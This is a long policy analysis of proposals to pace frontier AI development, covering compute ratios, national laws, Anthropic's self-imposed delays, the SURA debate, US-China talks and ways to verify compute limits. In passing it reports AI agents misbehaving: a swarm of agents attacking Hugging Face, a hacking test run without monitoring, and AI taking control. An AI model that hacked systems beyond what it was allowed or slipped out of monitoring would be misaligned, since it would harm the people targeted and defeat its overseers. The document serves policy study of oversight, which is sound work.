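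The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. But a leader that saves its lead for later may lose it to theft before then.

Amodei's November 2026 essay gives an idea of how much of a lead a company or country could give up by slowing down. He writes that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

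### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow frontier AI development without unacceptable harm to its national security. He accepts the safety case for slowing down and examines only the security question. The measures he considers include a cap on the computing power that companies use for frontier research, while they continue to sell their existing models. He thinks people worry too much about the American lead in research, which is only a few months. He considers the lead in computing power more important, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China.

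Parrack converts computing power into research speed. A company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but its research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments depend on the results of others. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could then match the Chinese company's research speed with about 29% of its own computing power and use the rest for customers, safety and security. If it used 57%, twice what the Chinese company has, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

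Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and its defences. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used that same amount of computing power, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

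Parrack adds that pacing might not slow a company down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company over a few months, and nobody knows whether going more slowly would have prevented the accidents.

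Other estimates also give the United States a large advantage in computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Dan Wang gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives 10 to 1. How much this advantage speeds up research is much less certain, and Parrack calls his own analysis preliminary.

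He considers three things that could overturn his conclusion. The first is that China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. If four companies split the American total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project. By the square-root rule, each company's research would be 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project's, which would still leave some room to slow down.

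The second danger is that export controls fail. In Rhodium Group's worst case for 2030, the American advantage in computing power falls to 3 times. If the gap between individual companies shrank in proportion, an American company would have about 1.2 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and would do research only about 8% faster. It could then hardly slow down without its Chinese counterpart gaining on it. Parrack's conclusion therefore depends on how well the United States enforces the controls, and it is stronger for the next two years than for the next five.

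The third is that the United States misjudges its lead and China pulls ahead. The figure of 1.9 assumes equally good models, but if AI does most of the research, the country with better models also has better researchers. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) makes this the main argument against slowing down. It quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could always build more missiles. Anduril sells AI weapons, so Brose has an interest in the answer, but he is right that this mistake could be hard to correct. That is a good reason to keep part of the lead in reserve, but a weaker reason not to slow down at all, since AI that improves itself that quickly would also be the hardest to control.

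### Do slower American companies slow their imitators?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4–8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil and no new methods to steal. This implies that Chinese developers would advance at a third to two-thirds of their present speed. If China was about to overtake, the United States could speed up again.

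The usual argument against American companies slowing down alone is that China would overtake the United States. *America First*, an essay about the same debate, points out that some people who make this argument also say Chinese models are good mainly because they copy American ones. If they are right about the copying, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests that researchers measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

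The limited evidence suggests that China depends only partly on American AI. The DeepSeek researchers who expected their lag to grow to nine months without access to American models did not expect Chinese progress to stop. *America First* itself notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use. So if the United States paused, China would probably take longer to catch up than the American lead alone suggests, but it would still catch up.

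The essay also suggests that American companies could release new models more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. This would preserve their lead and give everyone else more time to prepare for new abilities. But it would do little about accidents inside the companies, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### What could a law require?

A national law could spare each American company the fear that its domestic rivals will overtake it. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose one with almost no preparation, and describes four options:

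- Companies stop improving their frontier models for a time, and use all their computing power to serve customers with the models they have.
- Companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
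- Independent assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the law sets a maximum.

Under the second option, a company could describe ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator might not be able to tell. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the research they count as safety research. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the research and then have to give the results to its competitors. But companies might leave their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less useful.

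The third option would have the most effect if AI research were speeding up quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be much weaker than the newest one. Someone who doubts that research will speed up this way could accept the rule without expecting to lose much.

For the fourth option, the AI Futures Project gives an example limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Even under that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months. The group also uses 40% as an example of the risk that might remain if the United States slowed down alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. These are guesses by people who are more worried than most, but they suggest that even supporters of a national slowdown can see its benefits as limited.

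Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. The fifth part would control the pace of development, and Amodei favours doing this by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

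The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60–90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement has no clear starting point. A wait allows AI to help with research but gives people time to examine each new model before companies use it to develop the next one.

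*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's response. Lifland supports the first three parts of Amodei's proposal and likes the waiting period, but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for research than let them proceed whenever their safety measures seem good enough. Auditors can measure computing power, but people are bound to dispute whether a model is safe enough. Amodei's version has the advantage of slowing companies only where safety is lagging.

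#### Do state laws already slow anyone?

State laws now require large developers to disclose safety information, but none limits how fast they can develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar rules from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

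A company can obey all of this while developing AI as fast as it likes. California may have a small indirect effect on speed, because it can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. If the framework promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, that promise is not entirely voluntary. But the company writes the framework, and a fine of up to $1 million would hardly trouble a leading developer.

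Congress has been debating whether a federal law should override state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

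### What Anthropic has done by itself

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he thinks the industry is moving too fast, and he announced two ways Anthropic would slow down without waiting for a law.

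As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if needed. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

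Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much difference these steps would make. The table gives median delays, and he stresses that the uncertainty is large.

| Step | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

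The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. But Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The mathematician Olle Häggström can hardly find words for how short he thinks the 14-day wait is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60–90 days would add 12–18 months. These figures are upper limits, because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Researchers would actually keep working with the previous model, which may be why Lifland's estimates are much lower.

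Anthropic's steps gain weeks or months by either calculation. Whether that matters depends on how much work remains. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them very small would take many years of slower development, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If Lifland is right, even the whole American lead is much too short for that work.

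The delay in pretraining looks better as a security measure, which is largely what Amodei says it is. A thief can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet, so it makes sense to improve security before training it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and had other uses for its computers. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee might expose it. Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether the pause was real.

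### Would less careful companies fill the gap?

Häggström says a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. The usual reply is that stopping might not delay anything. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up and take more risks. Safety precautions take money and time, and he thinks only a company with a lead and some market power can spare them. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though Decker says his views are independent.

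In Gan's model, by contrast, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down somewhat. The model leaves out foreign rivals, but it shows that competitors will not necessarily speed up to fill the gap.

Another of StanislavKrym's readers gave a numerical argument for continuing. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most advanced AI, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops and the others continue, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

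But that calculation leaves out the chance that others would follow. If a general halt were certain to turn out well, stopping would be the better choice whenever the others were more than 50% likely to stop too. A temporary pause would require a much lower chance. Suppose that if the others didn't join, Anthropic would lose only part of its lead, lowering the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 75%. The pause would then be worth trying if the others were more than 20% likely to join. These numbers are invented, and a general halt might turn out badly, but the example shows why it matters so much whether a company can start again.

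### "Against SURA" and pausing together

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander started a long argument about this with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, in which supporters of SURA think that companies worried about alignment must stop, employees who share the worry should resign, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all whether or not anyone else does the same.

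Alexander would most like a pause that everyone agrees on, including governments. His second choice is for the companies most concerned about alignment to "work out a pause among themselves" (Alexander's reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace 2026).

Leading companies may be able to pause for much longer together than any one of them could alone. Suppose three careful companies are within a month of one another and six months ahead of everyone else. If the first company stops alone, it loses its lead within a month. If all three stop together, it takes six months for the next company to catch up. But a joint pause is useless if any company at the front refuses to join. American competition law might also treat such a deal as collusion, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first.

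If no pause is possible, Alexander falls back on what he calls Plan C, in which the careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. He objects to SURA because it would remove the careful companies from the race and leave nobody to carry out this plan.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C amounts to going as fast as possible. He writes that its supporters are more thoughtful than people who openly want America to dominate the world, but that both groups conclude they are the good side and should therefore accelerate. This objection is strong because under Plan C the careful companies speed up the whole race now and promise to slow down later, and they will have to keep that promise when their rivals are closest. Holding back a release also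 doesn't remove the danger from a powerful model already running inside the company.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in doing well without one. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between seeking a pause and preparing to go without it. People who resign from AI companies and explain why can draw attention to the danger, and he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even if the race continues.

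Much of the dispute depends on whether a company that pauses can later resume. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its frontier training, move the researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if the others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and tighten it later if others joined. Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause, try very hard to negotiate with China, and, if that fails, resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

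A conditional pause limits what the leader can lose, so it answers much of Alexander's objection. But it is hard to carry out, because the company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really following. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such evidence, and that persuading one to promise a conditional pause may therefore be no easier than persuading it simply to stop.

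## Can rivals agree to hold back and check on each other?

Rivals could agree to hold back, and because frontier AI needs very large numbers of chips, inspectors could already check a good part of such an agreement. But so far the United States, China and the leading AI companies have mostly agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to have their own safety measures audited. None of them has accepted a common limit on how fast it develops AI.

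### From a pause letter to a pacing plan

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No leading developer stopped, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about the research, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to check on developers,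 and they still lack good ways to do that.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to let companies and governments slow or pause frontier AI together (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back work with other countries on tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing the letter did not commit them to anything.

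The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by that evening. He thinks it was wise to ask for little, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was glad of the letter but found it too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately.

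Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, which sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same everyday access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

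Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk also reacted favourably. This was a big change from 2023, when the heads of these companies did not hold back, although letting outsiders watch a company does not slow it down.

### What the companies signed at the White House

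On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training frontier models should set up:

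- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is clearly a response to that summer's accidents. If all four layers had been working well at OpenAI in July, someone might have noticed that its hacking test was running without the usual monitoring.

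The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

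### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

The dialogue's clearest public result so far is a pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Trump and Xi Jinping set up the dialogue in September, at a three-day summit in Washington. Both governments confirmed that they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. The White House promised that the next exchange would take place by November.

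Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had hoped for more from that exchange, saying the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the military pledge the next day. He mentioned neither shared tests nor limits on development in the account reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its own session or the leaders only discussed AI when they met.

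In describing the pledge, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second wording could allow AI to carry out many small strikes alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge resembles a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

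The incident channel could be more useful. Suppose a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese hospitals from an American data centre. China might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know what happened, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own tests with the Hugging Face break-in. The governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

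| Text | What it commits its signers to | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nothing. It asks developers to pause for six months | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing. It asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing | No |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Only as a public promise |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Politically, not by treaty |
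| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Only "morally" |
| Shenzhen pledge, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Politically, with no published way to check |

### How much could rivals agree to?

Amodei describes several levels of agreement between the United States and China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Neither government would give up much, since neither gains much from letting terrorists make such weapons. To have much effect, the ban would need to cover developers as well as users. For example, it could require developers to keep a model's weights private if the model gives strong help with biological weapons.

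A more demanding agreement would require developers to test models before release, perhaps under a global standards body. The two countries could use the same tests while each examined its own models, so that neither had to hand over its best system. But testing before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Developers would have to test models before using them internally.

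Amodei thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder. But he argues that if both sides slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", each would lose little strategic advantage and everyone could be much safer. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

Broad pacing would go further and slow frontier development in general, for example by limiting the growth of training runs. If the computing power used in the largest runs now quadruples each year, it grows 16-fold in two years. Under a limit of doubling each year, the same growth would take four years.

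The limit would have a smaller effect on ability, because researchers also find ways to do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that these improvements are worth about a threefold increase in computing power each year. Together with the growth in computing power itself, they make current progress roughly equivalent to a 12-fold yearly increase, which the limit would reduce to sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to measure such growth, progress would be only about 28% slower. The negotiators would need a stricter limit, or some limit on research as well.

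A pause would stop the development of more capable AI altogether. It is the hardest of these agreements to get governments to accept, but parts of it might be easier to check than a speed limit. An inspector who finds a huge training run during a pause has found a violation. Under a speed limit, the inspector would need to know which model the company was using, when its training finished and how much of the research the model was doing.

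### Two plans for a long slowdown

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for stopping. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 calculations. GPT-4 probably took about 20 times that much. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating easier, and it would last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

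The 16-chip limit makes reaching 10^24 calculations slow. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years. A small company or university could therefore keep a few chips without raising much concern about their use.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* also relies on international agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had used the name "Plan A" in 2025 for a future in which governments cooperate well enough to slow AI down for about ten years. His Plan C is much like Scott Alexander's fallback plan, also called Plan C.

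The two groups share many fears but would restrain AI differently. MIRI wants to stop progress by limiting training runs to well below today's size. The AI Futures Project's proposals for American law would limit work on better models but not sales of existing ones. This approach would give safety researchers stronger models to study and cost companies less. MIRI's approach is safer if the next few generations of models are already too dangerous to build. Either could give Bengio's team enough time to find out whether Scientist AI works at full scale, but a leader pausing alone probably could not.

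MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up valuable uses of AI and America's technological lead, hurting financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they consider the present course worse in that respect. Many people who are less worried about superintelligence will find these losses and risks far too great.

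Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became more hopeful about such plans after the July letter. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that people would choose a wiser course, though he stressed that his numbers were guesses.

### How would anyone check?

Inspectors checking an agreement to limit frontier AI would first find out where the chips are, then what they are being used for, and then whether the company's staff give the same account.

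#### Declaring and counting chips

Each country would begin by declaring its advanced chips and the factories that make them. Inspectors could compare this list with the records of chipmakers and suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. There are few such companies, so a country would find it hard to hide large numbers of newly made chips.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. If SemiAnalysis is right about the scale of smuggling, Beijing would have to admit to having many restricted chips or begin the agreement with a false declaration. An amnesty for past smuggling would probably help more than punishment. New chips could also report their location. The Chip Security Act, which Amodei supports, would require this of advanced American chips sold abroad.

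#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and compare each site's electricity use with what that many chips should need. They could seal equipment and install cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but no agreement between the United States and China allows it.

They would also have to find undeclared data centres. How hard this is depends on the limit. The table compares MIRI's limit with a run 1,000 times as large, which is closer in size to recent frontier runs. It assumes that a hidden site uses H100s that each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

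| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 7 hours | 9 months |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power records would probably reveal it, but a site with 1,000 chips could fit inside an ordinary factory. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to check than MIRI's treaty, though it would allow far more dangerous models. Newer chips and better training methods will make small hidden sites more useful every year.

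#### Checking what the chips are doing

The operator of a declared data centre could serve customers by day and break the agreement at night. To catch this, inspectors would require the operator to record what the chips did, then pick some of the records at random and re-run the calculations. If the operator had falsified 1% of the records, inspectors who re-ran 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

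The two results have to match exactly for this to work well. Large groups of chips often give very slightly different answers to the same problem, and a cheater could pass off cheating as one of these differences. Mowshowitz notes that MIRI's researchers have reported that they can reproduce a model's internal calculations to the last bit if the operator records enough information. This is encouraging, but still far from a system that two rival powers would trust in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

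Companies will not want foreign inspectors to see their models. A sealed computer that both sides have examined could address this by re-running the recorded computations and reporting only whether the results match the records. Other researchers want to build limits into the chips themselves, similar to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of hardware that would run only programs with a proof. Both ideas are still at the research stage.

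Even a perfect record might not show what the work was for. In modern reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. An AI agent doing AI research looks even more like an ordinary customer's agent writing software. This is a serious problem for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the main reason to put people inside the companies.

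#### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine the company's finished products and how it trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. They could ask an engineer what a large computing job is for, which nobody can learn from a record of the chips' calculations alone. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

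The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The precedent is mixed, since large American banks had resident examiners before the 2008 financial crisis and several still needed rescuing. People who work inside a company for years may come to share its assumptions. A company that invites them voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A law could protect them by letting a regulator appoint them and requiring companies to keep them.

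Embedded evaluators would be less convincing to a foreign rival. China is unlikely to trust an American organisation such as METR to report on an American company, and Anthropic is unlikely to give a Chinese official a company laptop. Each country might instead embed its own evaluators and let the other check their reports against chip counts and re-run records. If both governments wanted to cheat, they could still defeat this system, but each would know only about its own cheating.

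#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret frontier project would need hundreds of skilled people, and any of them might talk. California already protects employees of large AI companies who report serious dangers. An international agreement could also give employees a safe way to report to inspectors. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a hidden data centre might be charged with spying, so whistleblowing would work better in the United States than in China.

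Intelligence services already monitor rivals and would continue to do so whatever the agreement said, so it would not need to add this monitoring. They can look for new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and track chip purchases or the movements of well-known researchers.

| Method | What it can reveal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Exists |
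| Counting chips on site | Missing or extra hardware | Practical, but no agreement allows it |
| Re-running recorded work | False accounts of what chips did | Research |
| Chips that enforce limits | Forbidden work, which they would block | Research |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and uses its models | Started at Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Legal protection in a few places |

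### Missiles and germs

The history of arms control supports both the hope that verification can work and the fear that an agreement without it will fail.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected the sites to confirm them, and watched each other destroy the weapons. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Good verification helped two bitter rivals disarm, but it could not keep them in the treaty, which ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

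The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

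Frontier AI resembles both cases. Chips are more like missiles, because factories make them in known places and inspectors can count them. New training methods are more like biology, because a small team can work on them in an ordinary building and the same work has harmless uses. So inspectors would have a good chance of checking an agreement about computing power, while checking a ban on research would depend heavily on defectors like Pasechnik.

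The Soviet programme also shows that a violation can stay hidden for years. Pasechnik defected about 14 years after the convention took effect. In AI, even a one-year delay in discovering a violation might be too long.

### Would China agree?

China's leaders have shown more public support for international AI rules than Trump has. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says the United States is willing to talk but rejects "a globalist scheme of control".

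Supporting rules in general is easier than admitting inspectors. China also has reasons to distrust American proposals, which it has dismissed as a Cold War tactic. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls, and Beijing can see this as an attempt to slow China through diplomacy as well as trade restrictions. In October 2023, the same week the United States tightened its chip controls, Xi launched AI principles that opposed blocking other countries' development of the technology.

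The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that an agreement would be bad for China. A runaway AI built in California could harm people in Shanghai. Chinese leaders who take that danger seriously should want to see inside American companies, and an agreement is probably their only peaceful way to do that. The United States could make this case more believable by accepting inspections and limits that hold back its own companies first, since they are ahead.

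American supporters of an agreement face a similar doubt about China. Its government may praise safety because rules would slow the country in the lead, and it might then ignore those rules itself. A small agreement that both sides can check, such as exchanging test results on one dangerous ability, would give them better evidence than each other's speeches, which can't settle the question.

### Can trade pressure produce a deal?

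Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" (using trade restrictions to hold back China's AI) to win limits that apply to both countries.

China has little reason to agree to freeze the gap if it can keep catching up without an agreement, but more reason if it expects the gap to widen. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, strict enforcement of chip controls leaves China much further behind than a deal would, provided that China's own chip production grows slowly. That gives American negotiators a lot to offer. If Chinese production grows fast, enforcement makes much less difference, which weakens the threat. So this kind of pressure probably works best in the next few years.

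A threat works only if the other side believes that reaching an agreement will end it. Many Americans want chip controls for military reasons and would oppose lifting them whatever China did about AI safety. China could also respond with its own restrictions on rare earths, which might lead to a trade war and no agreement.

Events in the autumn of 2026 offer a little evidence that pressure and talks can go together. The United States tightened its rules on rented chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on safety. However, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warn that the new rules will test the improved relations. The military pledge required little of either side, so it is weak evidence of whether pressure could win a pledge that required more.

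### What if someone cheats?

Some cheating is likely, but an agreement can survive it if the cheater gains little before the others find out. Suppose a country secretly keeps 5% of its computing power for forbidden research. By Parrack's square-root rule for research speed, the secret project would work at about 22% of full speed, so in six months it would make about as much progress as the whole country used to make in six weeks.

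This number is reassuring for an agreement that slows AI while models are still fairly manageable. It is less reassuring near the point where AI could take over AI research, because six weeks might then matter a lot. A secret project could also steal the results of everyone's permitted research, and the rule of thumb may not hold for small, well-chosen projects.

The parties need to plan how they will respond if they discover a violation. They could cut off the cheater's supply of chips, demand access to the hidden site or return to full speed themselves. In the formal models of pacing, cheating is unattractive because the cheater expects a rival to speed up in reply. If the only possible response is to abandon the whole agreement, governments may prefer to ignore small violations until they become large.

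### Would a deal mainly protect the leading companies?

Customers have reason to be suspicious when competing companies agree to hold back. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing down. Rules that preserve the present order would benefit Anthropic, and a rich company can more easily afford expensive tests.

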